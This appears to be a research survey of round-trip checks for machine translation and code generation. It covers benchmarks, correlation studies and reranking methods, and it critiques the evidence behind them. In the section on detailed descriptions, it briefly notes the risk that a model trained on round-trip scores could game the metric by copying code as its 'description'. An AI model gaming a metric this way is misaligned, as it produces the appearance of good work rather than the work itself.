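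The English-to-German round-trip scores rank systems almost perfectly, but they identify the better of two translations only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The German-to-English scores do slightly worse than guessing. Other automatic measures are also less accurate on individual sentences. The chrF measure, which counts runs of letters shared with a human translation, had an average sentence-level correlation of 0.27 into English and 0.45 out of it. This is better than the round trip, but far below chrF's correlations of about 0.95 for whole systems.

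Even this test is easier than the user's problem in one respect, because it compares two translations of the same sentence and any difficulty in the sentence affects both. A user with only one translation must decide whether its score is good enough, and the right threshold may vary with the sentence and the language. *SemMT* (2020), which presents a method for finding faults in translation systems, notes that Chinese and Japanese nouns usually have the same form in the singular and the plural, so a round trip from English can change the number even when the translation is good. A threshold that suits German might therefore reject too many Chinese translations.

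### Lost in Translation

Moon and colleagues tested systems built only to translate. In April 2026, Skorobogat and colleagues applied round-trip translation to general-purpose language models with a benchmark called Lost in Translation. They mainly criticized other multilingual benchmarks, which often consist of translated mathematics problems or factual quizzes and so reward reasoning or factual knowledge. They proposed the round trip as a more direct test of language ability.

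The benchmark has 200 English texts. A fifth are academic abstracts, a fifth are informal writing, and the rest test features such as implied meaning, politeness, and links between sentences. Each text goes through eight sequences of four languages before returning to English, which makes 1,600 samples. One sequence is Japanese, Korean, Chinese and Russian, and another is Portuguese, Quechua, Spanish and Guarani. The same model makes all five translations in a sequence.

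Grok 4.1 Fast, a language model, then compares the final English with the original. It follows Multidimensional Quality Metrics, a professional scheme that deducts 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one. The main result for each model is the percentage of samples that score at least 80, a common pass mark. The ranking of the 22 model configurations stayed nearly the same when the scoring method changed.

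#### The correlation of 0.94

Skorobogat and colleagues report a Spearman correlation of 0.94 between round-trip scores and ratings on LMArena, a website where users compare models' answers and vote for the better one. For this comparison, models translated texts from English into one other language and back, rather than through the four-language sequences. The study used seven widely spoken languages for these round trips, including Chinese, German and Spanish.

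The 0.94 correlation also rests on only six model configurations: Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Qwen3-235B, each with and without written reasoning before the answer. With six items, a coefficient of 0.94 means that the two rankings differ only by a swap of one pair of neighbors. A second such swap would reduce it to 0.89. Only six of the 720 possible orders agree with a given ranking at least this closely, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the six configurations come from three model families, and two versions of the same model are hardly independent tests. Skorobogat and colleagues present the coefficient as a contrast with other benchmarks, not as a standalone hypothesis test. On the same six configurations, a translated mathematics test had a correlation of −0.09 with the user ratings, and a test of regional knowledge had −0.26.

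LMArena ratings also come from votes on answers to all sorts of requests, and users may prefer an answer because it is clearer, more helpful or better written. High agreement with these ratings suggests that round trips reflect something users value in a multilingual model. It doesn't show that a translation with a good reconstruction is faithful, and it certainly doesn't show that the check can pick out a single model's bad translations.

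#### Do models hide errors on the way back?

Skorobogat and colleagues built a separate set of 60 sentences to test the old objection that a bad translation can be translated back into good English. They sent each sentence through the same eight sequences, for 480 samples. The sentences contained idioms, words with several meanings, shifts between formal and casual language, physical words used for abstract ideas, and grammar that misleads the reader until late in the sentence.

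These sentences were harder than those in the main benchmark, with an average of 41% of samples passing, compared with 53%. Idioms had the lowest pass rate, at 35%. The models' ranking barely changed, with a correlation of 0.95 between their average scores on the two sets. Skorobogat and colleagues also inspected translations by hand and found that stronger models often kept awkward wording in the final English instead of correcting it, which they attributed to the instruction to translate faithfully. From this they concluded that modern models largely overcome the classical criticisms of round trips.

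The ranking can't support that conclusion. Both sets of scores come from round trips, so the rankings could still agree if models hid errors in both. To test the conclusion directly, someone would need to score the intermediate translations and count how many bad ones led to good English. The manual inspection is better evidence because it covers the intermediate translations, but it shows only that models often preserve awkwardness. The translation prompt also specified "natural, idiomatic" language, which could lead a model to smooth out a strange phrase.

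The low pass rates show that the round trip doesn't hide every error, since many reached the final English. They don't establish how many others disappeared, or whether the two steps shared a mistake.

#### Low-resource languages

The largest differences were between languages with plenty of digital text (high-resource languages) and those with little (low-resource languages). The table gives the percentage of samples that passed for four of the models.

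| Model | High-resource sequences | African sequence | South American sequence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.0 | 78.5 | 40.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B, without reasoning | 89.0 | 60.0 | 4.0 |
| GLM-5, with reasoning | 89.8 | 30.5 | 7.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, without reasoning | 81.3 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

DeepSeek's results show that a good score in one group of languages is weak evidence of a good score in another. However, because each text passes through a sequence of languages, the cause of a low score is hard to identify. The South American sequence includes Portuguese and Spanish as well as Quechua and Guarani, and a serious error at any step can spoil the result. If a model preserved the meaning 90% of the time at each of five independent steps, only 59% of texts would keep their meaning to the end. A low score could therefore come from one very weak language or from several slightly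 weak ones. Skorobogat and colleagues acknowledge that their design obscures performance in single languages.

### M-GATE

*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) avoids that problem by using one language at a time. The benchmark, published in August 2026 by a team at the language-services company RWS, has a model translate 100 English sentences into each of 29 languages, then has the same model translate them back in a separate request. The team tested 53 models in 82 configurations.

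Three small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google score how well the meaning survived, from 1 to 5. For nearly every sentence, they also receive a written statement of the meaning that has to survive. One sample sentence begins "I'm not saying he lied, but" and then says that the man's figures don't match the source documents. According to the statement, the speaker is implying dishonesty while keeping the ability to deny it. A reconstruction that keeps the denial but loses the accusation scores only 3. The statement gives the judges part of the intent that they might miss if they only compared the original and the reconstruction, but an ordinary user's request doesn't come with one.

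Burkert and colleagues left out deliberately ambiguous sentences, wordplay, and sentences whose grammar misleads the reader. They argue that a round trip can't score these fairly, because a translator usually has to choose one meaning. Skorobogat and colleagues included misleading grammar when they tested for hidden errors, so some of the failures in that test may be false alarms.

For most comparisons, Burkert and colleagues used the 50 hardest sentences and converted the scores to a scale from 0 to 1. The best configuration, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, scored 0.82, and the weakest scored 0.40. Averaged over all models, German scored 0.88 and Portuguese 0.89, while Quechua scored 0.30 and Guarani 0.31. The low scores suggest that Quechua and Guarani are the languages that break the South American sequence in Lost in Translation. Across the 29 languages, scores correlated at 0.86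 with the logarithm of each language's share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. Newer models scored higher, and the best recent ones reached about 0.74 on low-resource languages.

Translating back into English may lose some of the meaning, so this step may be least reliable for the languages where a check would be most useful.

While looking for harder sentences, Burkert and colleagues found that recent models usually preserved numbers, dates, idioms and conditional statements. The information they lost most consistently was who did what. When a passage mentioned two people of the same gender and only the context showed which one a pronoun meant, the reconstruction often kept the events but dropped the person responsible. For example, "She dismissed his concerns" might return as "the concerns were dismissed". A hurried reader could easily miss the difference, because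 the reconstruction reads well and mentions the same event.

#### What the human annotators validated

Burkert and colleagues compared their three model judges with three professional linguists, who scored 300 round trips through 12 languages. The linguists worked independently and didn't see the models' scores. The linguists' average score for each round trip correlated with the models' average at 0.78, while pairs of linguists agreed with each other at about 0.71. Agreement between models and linguists was just as strong for low-resource languages, which makes sense because both were comparing English with English.

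This is evidence about individual items, unlike the 0.94 from Lost in Translation. Even so, the human and model averages typically differed by 0.69 points on the five-point scale, enough to change some verdicts near a pass mark. The sample also contained equal numbers of low, middling and high scores. A wide spread usually raises a correlation, so the correlation could be lower in normal use, where most round trips score near the top.

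But the linguists saw only the original English, the reconstruction, and the same statements of meaning and scoring examples as the models, not the translations in the other languages. Their ratings therefore validate the comparison of *x* with *x'*, the last part of the check, but can't show whether *y*, the translation a user would receive, was faithful. If a mistranslation came back as the original sentence, the linguists and the models would both give the reconstruction a 5, and their agreement would count as evidence that the check works.

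Burkert and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the two directions can cancel out. To link good reconstruction to good translation, they cite Aiken and Park's study and the correlation reported by Skorobogat and colleagues, so their argument again depends on six model configurations. However, they kept all the intermediate translations from the 300 round trips. Bilingual raters could score these translations to show how often a bad one received a high round-trip score and a good one a low score.

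## Correlation studies in code generation

Research on code mostly uses output-side comparison, in which a model turns a description back into a program and tests check whether the new program behaves like the original. As in translation, the best-known result is a correlation across models, which may be weak evidence about one user's program.

### Round-trip correctness

Allamanis and colleagues have a model describe a passage of working code in at most 128 characters. The description then replaces the passage as a "TODO" comment, the kind programmers leave for unfinished work, and the same model writes code to implement it.

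In the notation used earlier, *y* is the original code, *x'* is a description of it, and *y'* is the code written from that description. The function sim is 1 if *y'* passes every test and 0 if it doesn't:

```
RTC(y)  = average of sim(y, y') over several x' and y'

lift(y) = RTC(y) − average of sim(y, y') when x' is "TODO: Implement."
```

RTC stands for round-trip correctness. The researchers sampled three descriptions of each passage and generated one program from each, so a passage could score 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

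One passage that scored 1/3 came from a function that skips recently seen items. When the function's window of recent items is full, the passage lowers the count of the oldest item, which is about to drop out. One description omitted the condition that the window must be full, and the code written from it failed. Another description was a hallucination. The description that worked kept the condition but included the phrase "discard the oldest element", so the new code removed the item, whereas the original only read it. The behavior was the same because the window drops its oldest item automatically.

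The lift controls for a model's ability to guess code from the surrounding context. If a function is called `is_palindrome`, a model may write it correctly without any description. The table shows results for four of the seven models on HumanEval, a set of 164 introductory Python problems. The standard score is the percentage of problems a model solves on its first attempt from the human-written description.

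| Model | Standard score | Round trip | Without a description | Lift |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PaLM 2-S | 19.5 | 8.3 | 8.5 | −0.2 |
| Gemini Nano 2 | 33.4 | 18.9 | 15.2 | 3.7 |
| Gemini 1 Pro | 63.4 | 34.8 | 15.2 | 19.6 |
| DeepSeekCoder 33B | 75.6 | 40.2 | 9.8 | 30.4 |

Most of Gemini Nano 2's round-trip score would have been there without its descriptions. For DeepSeekCoder, the descriptions made most of the difference.

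All of these models date from 2023 or early 2024, so their scores are now outdated. The correlation between round-trip scores and standard scores is a more lasting result. The Pearson correlation was 0.96 on both HumanEval and ARCADE, a set of data-science problems. With seven models, 0.96 is compatible with a true correlation from about 0.75 to 0.99, and five of the seven came from two model families. Size alone can't explain the correlation, though, because the three PaLM 2 models had the same number of parameters and their round-trip and standard scores still rose together.

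The method's main advantage is that it needs no human-written descriptions. Allamanis and colleagues applied it to 5,961 passages from 58 open-source projects and found that scores differed widely between projects. Both Gemini models scored well on a collection of textbook algorithms and badly on jedi, a tool that analyzes Python code. A developer could use these scores to see where a model is weak.

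The loop starts from code that is already correct, so every failure would be a false alarm if the loop were used as an output-side check. DeepSeekCoder's score of 40.2% means that such a check would have rejected about 60% of correct HumanEval programs. The experiment includes no incorrect programs, so it doesn't measure how many errors the check would catch. It measures whether the descriptions carry enough information for the same model to rebuild the code's behavior.

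### Round trips for code edits

Allamanis and colleagues also tried the method on changes to code. The model receives the old and new versions of a passage and describes the difference. It is then given only the old version and the description, and has to make the same change.

For code editing, a result counted as correct only if it matched the real edit exactly. Similarity scores were nearly useless because most edits leave most of the code unchanged. On 1,000 edits from GitHub, Gemini Nano 2 and Gemini Pro had almost the same BLEU scores, 72.3 and 73.7, but Nano 2 reproduced 5.2% of the edits exactly and Pro reproduced 12.9%.

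Each edit came with a reviewer's comment. In one case, the reviewer had asked the programmer to check whether a program called JMeter had finished after the first command, but the recorded edit replaced "localhost", a name for the user's own computer, with its numerical address. All three of Gemini Pro's descriptions mentioned the new address, and each was enough to reproduce the exact edit, for a score of 100%.

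Allamanis and colleagues treat the comment as a bad label, which is reasonable if the aim is to test the model's descriptions. But if the comment was a request and the edit was an attempt to fulfill it, the edit received a perfect round-trip score even though it did something else, because the round trip never used the comment.

### Starting from a specification

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Min, Ding and colleagues (2023) start the round trip with the request. Their framework, IdentityChain, has a model write a program from a written specification. The model then describes its own program, writes a new program from that description, and continues this way for up to five rounds.

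A model is *self-consistent* on a specification if each program it writes means the same as the description it generates from that program and the next program it generates from that description. It is *strongly self-consistent* if the first program also does what the specification asked. The difference between the two scores is the share of specifications for which an output-side check misses an error because the model wrote a wrong program and then kept reproducing it.

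Min and colleagues compare two programs by running both on the same tests and counting how often the results match. Checking only whether each program passes would miss differences between two wrong programs that fail the same test for different reasons. After the first program, they replace informative function names such as `has_close_elements` with `func`, the same precaution Sun and colleagues took.

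The study tested eleven models, including GPT-4, on HumanEval and MBPP, another set of Python exercises. Strong self-consistency over five rounds was up to 78.0% lower than accuracy on the first program. At that rate, a model that solved 50 problems at first would stay correct through all five rounds on only 11. Self-consistency alone fell by up to 43.8% between the first round and the fifth. More accurate models were not always more self-consistent.

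That last finding seems to conflict with the 0.96 correlation, and Allamanis and colleagues present it as a contrast with their own. The methods' different starting points can explain the conflict. Round-trip correctness starts from correct code whose behavior the model has to recover, so a wrong program always counts against it. IdentityChain starts from a specification, and a model that misreads it can still get credit for self-consistency by repeating the misreading.

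IdentityChain starts from a request but doesn't compare the request with its reconstruction. Min and colleagues explain that the original specification can't serve as the correct answer for the new description, because a faithful description of a wrong program should differ from the specification. This is right for their purpose of testing whether the model describes its own code accurately, but a check for users should warn them about that difference. Strong self-consistency does take the request into account, but only through tests already written for it, which most users don't have.

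### What the loop loses

A failed round trip might mean only that a short English description left something out. *Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?* (Maveli, Vergari and Cohen, 2026) removes English from the round trip. Its benchmark, RoundTripCodeEval (RTCE), uses compression programs, which shorten a text so that another program can restore it exactly. Run-length encoding, for example, turns "AAAB" into "A three times, B once". The model receives the code and an input, must work out the result without running anything, and is scored on exact matches. In some tasks it receives only the compression code and must work backward from the compressed text.

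The researchers tested 15 open models with up to 33 billion parameters on 250 inputs. The strongest, QwQ-32B, gave the exact answer for 32% of run-length encodings and 26% of decodings. If success in the two directions were independent, it would get both right for about 8% of texts. The gap between encoding and decoding was much larger for arithmetic coding, which represents a whole text as one number between 0 and 1. With five attempts per input, QwQ-32B encoded 27.6% of texts correctly but decoded only 2.3%. For Huffman coding, which gives common symbols shorter codes, no model produced a correct encoding from the encoder's code, though QwQ-32B decoded 7.9% correctly.

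Maveli and colleagues report that models often pass the separate tasks and still fail the combined round trip. Their main results give separate scores for each direction, so they are better evidence of uneven performance between directions than of how often models fail only the combined task. Asking a model to review and revise its answer helped in the first round but added little in the next. The tested models are far behind today's best, and a practical check would run the code instead of having a model simulate it. The finding that skill in the forward step is weak evidence of skill in the backward step still applies, so anyone building a check needs to measure both.

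#### Mistakes as test material

*Round-Trip Mutation Testing* (Hamidi, Richter and colleagues, 2026) uses failed round trips as mutants, the slightly altered copies of a program that programmers make to check whether their tests detect the changes. The usual tools make mechanical changes, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus. Hamidi and colleagues wanted mutants that resembled misunderstandings, so they had GPT-4o-mini describe a function and rewrite it from the description.

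One function turns a line of text into a comment, adding a space at the front unless the line begins with a space or one of `! : # ' %`. The description of the function was mostly accurate but didn't list the punctuation marks, and the code regenerated from it checked for `- = *` instead. Both versions would treat ordinary text identically, so only a test on a line beginning with one of these marks could reveal the difference.

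The study used 40 functions with real bugs from five open-source Python projects and made ten mutants of each. When the prompt asked for precise descriptions, about a third of the rewritten functions crashed and two thirds ran but behaved differently from the original. Only 2% behaved the same on every test, and this fell to 0.25% when the prompt asked for each function's general purpose instead.

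These figures overstate the false-alarm rate of an output-side check, which would be disastrous if it were really this high. A mutant's text must by definition differ from the original, so the figures exclude exact copies. The model was also small, and it rewrote functions without being given the other parts of the project they depended on. Allamanis and colleagues, by contrast, left some of the surrounding code in place.

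Hamidi and colleagues then simulated a developer who adds tests because they expose mutants, and counted how often those tests also exposed the real bug. With only four tests, those chosen using round-trip mutants found about 4.3 times as many bugs as those chosen using mechanical ones. But detection with round-trip mutants levelled off at 44.6%, while mechanical mutants eventually reached 74.5%. One reason was that the round-trip mutants were more repetitive, with only about a fifth failing a distinctive set of tests, compared with 38% of the mechanical ones. The mistakes a model makes on a round trip therefore closely resemble some real bugs but cover a limited range.

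#### Does a deliberate change survive?

A round trip can also lose a change that someone has just made. Dao, Bucaioni and Cicchetti tested this in *Change-Aware Round-Trip Benchmarking of LLMs for Reliable and Efficient Artifact Co-Evolution*, using database schemas, which define a database's tables, and class diagrams, which show the kinds of object in a program and how they relate. They made one edit to a schema, then prompted a model to convert the schema into a class diagram, and the diagram back into a schema, while preserving the edit.

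Ten schemas and ten types of edit gave 100 cases per model. The edit was still there at the end in 82 cases for Gemini 2.5, 70 for DeepSeek V3, 68 for GPT-5 and 46 for Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B. Most of the losses had already happened in the class diagram. Adding up the four models' results shows which edits were most likely to disappear:

| Edit | Survived, out of 40 |
|---|---:|
| Delete an attribute | 37 |
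| Rename a class | 35 |
| Split a class in two | 33 |
| Rename an attribute | 20 |
| Restrict an attribute to a fixed list of values | 19 |
| Change how many items a relationship allows | 17 |

Dao and colleagues stress that large reorganizations, such as splitting a class, were the hardest to carry out in full. But these edits usually left some trace. The edits most likely to be lost entirely included small restrictions, whose absence is easy to overlook. One edit limited each "Pair" to a single value, but GPT-5's class diagram allowed many, as the design had before the edit.

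Dao and colleagues also found that the return trip partly repaired some errors, which they call "self-healing". When DeepSeek V3 handled split classes, on average 66% of the lines in its diagrams were correct, compared with 88% in the final schemas. The file formats differ, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable. Still, a user who wanted the diagram could get a faulty one even though the original and final schemas matched well.

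"Error masking" occurs when the final schema is valid but preserves a mistake from the diagram. Comparing the final schema with the starting one would reveal the mistake, but checking only that the file loads would not.

### Passing the same tests

Most of these results depend on tests, and tests cover only some of a program's possible inputs. Suppose a user asks for a function that returns the number of days in February of a given year, and the model writes:

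```
def february_days(year):
    return 29 if year % 4 == 0 else 28
```

This function gives 29 days whenever the year is divisible by 4. In the modern calendar, a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400, so the function is wrong for 1900 and 2100. Tests for 2000, 2023 and 2024 miss the error because a correct function returns the same results for those years.

The two functions disagree in only 3 of every 400 years. MBPP and an expanded HumanEval, the two benchmarks that Min and colleagues used, average roughly 3 and 16 tests per problem. Three randomly chosen years would miss the difference about 98% of the time, and 16 would miss it about 89%. Programmers don't choose tests at random, though, and a careful one would include 1900.

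Tests in real projects can be much weaker than this. When Allamanis and colleagues sampled passages from open-source code, they could delete about 40% of them without changing any test result. For those passages, an empty reply would have counted as a perfect reconstruction. They removed these cases from the study, which ensures that deleting any remaining passage changes a test result, but the tests might still miss an error in a detail.

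In *SONAR*, Dristi and Dwyer (2026) replace written tests with differential fuzzing, in which a program generates many inputs and runs both versions on each one. With 1,000 random years, the chance of missing the leap-year error falls to about 0.05%. But their score is the share of inputs on which the two programs agree, so the faulty function would still score about 99%. A user's check would have to treat any disagreement as important. Checks based on formal specifications can cover every input, but only if the specification is right.

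Dristi and Dwyer used the method to grade descriptions of code. They labeled which description in each pair was more correct and kept the 84 pairs on which they agreed. Their score matched the labels for 96% of these pairs. Two language models that graded the descriptions by reading them, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, matched the labels for 51% and 60%. Running the rebuilt code seems to reveal errors that a reader misses, although dropping the disputed pairs probably made the task easier.

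The study also gives correlations for individual descriptions instead of whole models. The score correlated at 0.41 with whether a model could write a working Java version from the same description, and at 0.59 with whether it could write a working version designed to run faster. Both are well below 0.96, and some of the agreement is built in because those tasks also consist of writing code from the description. But none of the five text-similarity scores it was compared with had a correlation above 0.15 on either task.

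### Detailed and general descriptions

Even perfect tests would leave a problem with the description itself. The faulty February function could come back as either of these:

| Description | Compared with the request | Code written from the description |
|---|---|---|
| "Returns the number of days in February of a given year" | Matches, so the error is missed | Probably uses the full leap-year rule and disagrees for 1900 |
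| "Returns 29 if the year is divisible by 4, otherwise 28" | Differs, if the reader knows the full rule | Repeats the faulty rule and agrees everywhere |

With the general description, request-side comparison misses the mistake, but output-side comparison may catch it if the tests include a year such as 1900. With the detailed description, the reverse is true. This is a reason to use both comparisons, but output-side comparison catches the mistake only because the description is too vague to reproduce the program. That vagueness also causes false alarms. If the user had wanted the old Julian calendar, in which every fourth year is a leap year, the function would be right, but the check might still reject it.

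Round-trip correctness favors detailed descriptions. A line-by-line paraphrase gives the model everything it needs to rebuild the code, even if it never explains what the code is for. A model could even copy the code as its description and get a perfect score. Allamanis and colleagues consider this unlikely in ordinary use but warn that training a model to maximize the score could teach it to do so. Their 128-character limit on descriptions makes copying harder, but they still saw descriptions that listed low-level operations instead of explaining the logic, especially for short passages.

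Dristi and Dwyer measured this tendency separately. They had three models each write three programs from the same description and calculated how much the nine programs differed. Descriptions with more implementation detail lead to more similar programs, so they score lower for generality. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an average correctness score of 0.88, but its descriptions often went through the code step by step and scored low for generality. Across the models they tested, prompts that asked for less implementation detail or gave examples raised the generality score by up to about 10 percentage points, while correctness stayed about the same.

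## Choosing the interpretation that best reproduces the request

A model can write several outputs for one request, and the backward step can help choose among them. Experiments that do this measure how many more requests the system gets right because of the backward step, which is a more practical measure than a correlation. Most of them also use the user's request in the comparison, unlike most round trips for code.

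### The scoring rule

The system first produces a list of candidate outputs, then gives each one a score:

```
score(y) = log p(y | x) + λ · log p(x | y)
```

The first term measures the probability the forward model assigns to the output *y* given the request *x*. The second measures the probability a backward model assigns to the user's exact words given the output. The weight λ sets how much the second term counts. Logarithms of probabilities are negative, so the best score is the one closest to zero.

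The backward model can score the original request directly instead of writing a reconstruction. It assigns each word of the request a probability based on the output and the preceding words. This removes the separate comparison step, but it rewards outputs that help the model predict the user's wording as well as the meaning.

Suppose a model proposes two queries for "Show me the customers who have not ordered since March." Query A finds customers with no order in March, and query B finds customers with no order after March, which is what the manager wants. The probabilities here are invented:

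| | Query A | Query B |
|---|---:|---:|
| *p*(*y* \| *x*) | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| *p*(*x* \| *y*) | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| log *p*(*y* \| *x*) | −0.69 | −1.20 |
| log *p*(*x* \| *y*) | −6.91 | −5.30 |
| **Score with λ = 1** | **−7.60** | **−6.50** |

The forward model assigns A a higher probability. But someone who wanted B would be five times as likely to use the manager's words, so B has the better total score. The choice switches from A to B once λ exceeds about 0.32.

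By Bayes' rule, if all the probabilities were accurate, log *p*(*x* | *y*) would equal log *p*(*y* | *x*) + log *p*(*x*) − log *p*(*y*). The score's second term, log *p*(*x* | *y*), would therefore count the forward probability again and penalize outputs that are common in general. The numbers in the table are consistent with this if query A is about eight times as common as query B across all requests. But then A would have a 50% chance of being right and B only 30%, so switching to B would usually be a mistake. The selection rule can improve accuracy only where the forward probabilities are wrong and the backward ones help correct them, and finding out how often that happens requires experiments.

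### Reranking semantic parses

In *Reranking for Neural Semantic Parsing*, Yin and Neubig (2019) tested the idea on four datasets. GEO and ATIS contain questions about geography and flights, which a parser turns into logical formulas. DJANGO pairs lines of Python code with detailed descriptions, and CONALA pairs programmers' questions from Stack Overflow with short Python solutions. An existing parser supplied 5 candidates for each formula and 15 for each piece of code.

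The researchers trained a separate backward model on correct pairs and tuned the weights on held-out examples. Their score also included the length of the output and a model that matches words in the request with parts of the output.

One ATIS request was for all nonstop round-trip flights between two cities. The parser's first choice left out "round trip" but had a log probability of −2.0, slightly better than the correct formula's −2.3. The backward scores were much further apart, at −11.1 for the incomplete formula and −4.2 for the correct one, so the reranker chose the latter.

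The table shows accuracy as a percentage, except for CONALA, where the main measure was BLEU on a scale of 0 to 100. "Best possible" is the result of always choosing the best candidate on the list.

| Dataset | Parser alone | All features | Without reconstruction | Best possible |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GEO | 88.8 | 89.1 | 88.9 | 90.9 |
| ATIS | 87.6 | 88.4 | 87.8 | 90.4 |
| DJANGO | 77.3 | 80.2 | 78.1 | 84.0 |
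| CONALA (BLEU) | 24.4 | 30.1 | 28.4 | 37.1 |

The difference between the second and third columns of numbers shows the effect of reconstruction alone. The effect is clearest on DJANGO, where the difference is 2.1 points and results varied by only about 0.4 points between training runs. On GEO, the difference is 0.2 points and the variation is about 1 point, so the difference could easily be due to chance. On CONALA, BLEU rose by almost 6 points with all the features, but the share of programs that exactly matched the reference rose only from 2.5% to 2.8%.

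DJANGO is also an unusually favorable test, because its descriptions often restate the code almost word for word and the backward model could copy variable names from the code into the request. A shop manager's question reveals much less about the query.

#### Reconstruction during training

Other parsers use the backward model in training. Cheng and Lapata (2018), in *Weakly-supervised Neural Semantic Parsing with a Generative Ranker*, trained a parser on questions and answers without correct formulas. Such training also rewards formulas that reach the right answer by accident. For "which baseball teams were coached by dave eiland", the parser favored a formula that looked up teams in batting records. The researchers added a backward model so that training would favor formulas from which it could recover the question.

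This step alone raised scores only slightly, from 17.30 to 17.33 out of 100 on the GRAPHQUESTIONS dataset and from 32.4 to 33.1 on SPADES. The SPADES score reached 35.5 once the backward model was also taught which phrases usually go with which database relations. This suggests that a backward model needs knowledge of the subject for its judgments to be useful.

In *Semantic Parsing with Dual Learning*, Cao, Zhu and colleagues (2019) trained the forward and backward models together. The parser earned a reward when its formula was well formed and when the backward model could recover the question from it. Accuracy rose from 85.7% to 88.6% on ATIS and from 76.0% to 78.6% on OVERNIGHT, a dataset covering eight subjects. These gains don't show the effect of reconstruction alone, because the training also included the reward for well-formed formulas and a second loop that began with formulas.

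Cao, Zhu and colleagues had to keep mixing in correct pairs to stop the two models from deteriorating. They also suspected that on complex questions the models could settle into producing formulas that lose part of the meaning while the rewards stay high. Training on a round-trip score can thus create new errors that both models share.

### Coder-Reviewer reranking

*Coder Reviewer Reranking for Code Generation* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2022) uses the scoring rule with λ = 1 and no additional training. The same language model serves as the "Coder", which writes programs from an instruction, and the "Reviewer", which calculates the probability of the instruction when it follows a program.

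The study covered eight models and six datasets. The table gives the accuracy of Codex002, the strongest of the models, when choosing among 25 programs, excluding any that crashed. MBPP-S is a cleaned-up version of MBPP, Plotting contains questions about drawing charts, and Spider is a text-to-SQL dataset. The two middle columns show the better of two versions of each score, one of which averages over the length of the text.

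| Dataset | Random choice | Forward only | Both terms | Backward only |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Plotting | 57.6 | 59.4 | 68.0 | 65.2 |
| HumanEval | 49.2 | 60.2 | 62.5 | 61.2 |
| MBPP-S | 58.8 | 60.5 | 64.4 | 59.5 |
| MBPP | 58.1 | 60.7 | 66.4 | 66.9 |
| Spider | 65.2 | 74.1 | 74.5 | 67.5 |

Across all models and datasets, adding the backward term helped in 43 of 48 cases. The largest gain was about 17 points, on Plotting, but much of that gain reflects a weak baseline, since the small model's forward scores were less accurate than random choice (11.0% against 13.4%). The baseline matters for Codex002 too. On HumanEval, the backward term added 11.6 points to the plain forward score but only 2.3 to the length-averaged one.

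The gain on Spider, the closest of these datasets to the manager's problem, was only 0.4 points, and two of the eight models did worse there with the backward term, by 2.0 and 2.7 points. Running the candidate queries and choosing the one with the most typical result gave Codex002 75.2% without any backward step.

Zhang and colleagues show that their rule favors programs with high mutual information with the instruction, meaning programs that are likely given this instruction but not likely in general. They also tried subtracting a penalty for generally common programs, which should be equivalent under Bayes' rule. On HumanEval, this scored 55.3% and Coder-Reviewer scored 56.7%. The length-averaged versions scored 50.7% and 62.5%, respectively. The model's probabilities are therefore not perfectly consistent with each other, which is why a second reading of the program can add information.

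#### Short, repetitive and copied programs

Each half of the score has a weakness. The forward term multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens (the words and symbols) in a program, so longer programs tend to score lower. A 100-token program with a probability of 0.95 per token has a total probability of about 0.006. An empty function with two tokens at 0.1 each scores higher, at 0.01, even though each of its tokens is much less likely.

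Averaging over the length fixes this but favors repetition. Once a program has printed 1, 2 and 3 on separate lines, the next line is almost certain, so every further line improves the average.

The backward term favors programs that repeat the request. When Zhang and colleagues inserted a function containing only a comment that repeated the instruction, the Reviewer tended to rank it highly. Comments and function names leak the request in the same way in other round-trip checks. The combined score handled all three kinds of bad program better than either term alone, because each kind was usually improbable in at least one direction.

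The researchers also removed empty and highly repetitive programs, deleted comments, blanked out printed messages and standardized function names before scoring. Without these precautions, Codex002's accuracy on HumanEval fell by 7.1 points for the plain forward score and by 3.5 for both the Reviewer and the combination. It fell by only 1.2 points for random choice, so the scoring methods favored the bad programs. More candidates can make this worse, since each one could be a bad program with a high score. On three Python datasets, the plain forward score started to lose accuracy after five or ten candidates.

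#### Comparing candidates through their descriptions

Cao, Apel and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Reasoning Improves LLM Code Generation*, repeated the comparison on four open models newer than Codex, the largest with 70 billion parameters. Their method, CodeRSA, has the model write a description of each of ten candidate programs, then uses these descriptions as examples of what the user might have said instead.

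In the March example, the description of query B might be "customers with no order after March". CodeRSA calculates how much better the manager's words predict query A than this description does. It makes the same calculation for query B, using the description of A. The query with the larger advantage wins. Each candidate's final score combines its share of wins with its average probability across the original request and all the descriptions.

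CodeRSA had the best average accuracy in 10 of 12 model-dataset combinations and consistently beat Coder-Reviewer. It uses its descriptions to contrast candidates, so vagueness shared by all the descriptions does less harm than it would in an ordinary comparison.

### Selecting mathematical statements

Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined reconstruction with a kind of vote in *Autoformalizing Mathematical Statements by Symbolic Equivalence and Semantic Consistency*. A model wrote ten formal versions of each problem in Isabelle, a language for computer-checked mathematics. Automated provers grouped logically equivalent versions, and versions in larger groups scored higher. Separately, the model translated each version back into English, and the researchers measured the embedding similarity between the translation and the original problem.

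At least one of ten versions was right 19.5 to 26.5 percentage points more often than a single version was, and the researchers hoped to close this gap. The table shows how often GPT-4's top-ranked version was right. MATH and miniF2F are sets of competition problems. In the baseline, GPT-4 ranked its own ten versions.

| Method | MATH | miniF2F |
|---|---:|---:|
| Baseline | 37.5 | 32.9 |
| Reconstruction only | 39.5 | 34.9 |
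| Equivalence only | 42.0 | 41.1 |
| Both | 45.3 | 43.6 |

Reconstruction alone added 2.0 points on each dataset, and combining it with the vote added 3.3 and 2.5 points to the vote's score. Across the study's five models, reconstruction alone added between 0.8 and 5.9 points. The researchers used MATH results to choose the weight for the combination, which may slightly inflate the combined score on MATH, though a fairly wide range of weights worked.

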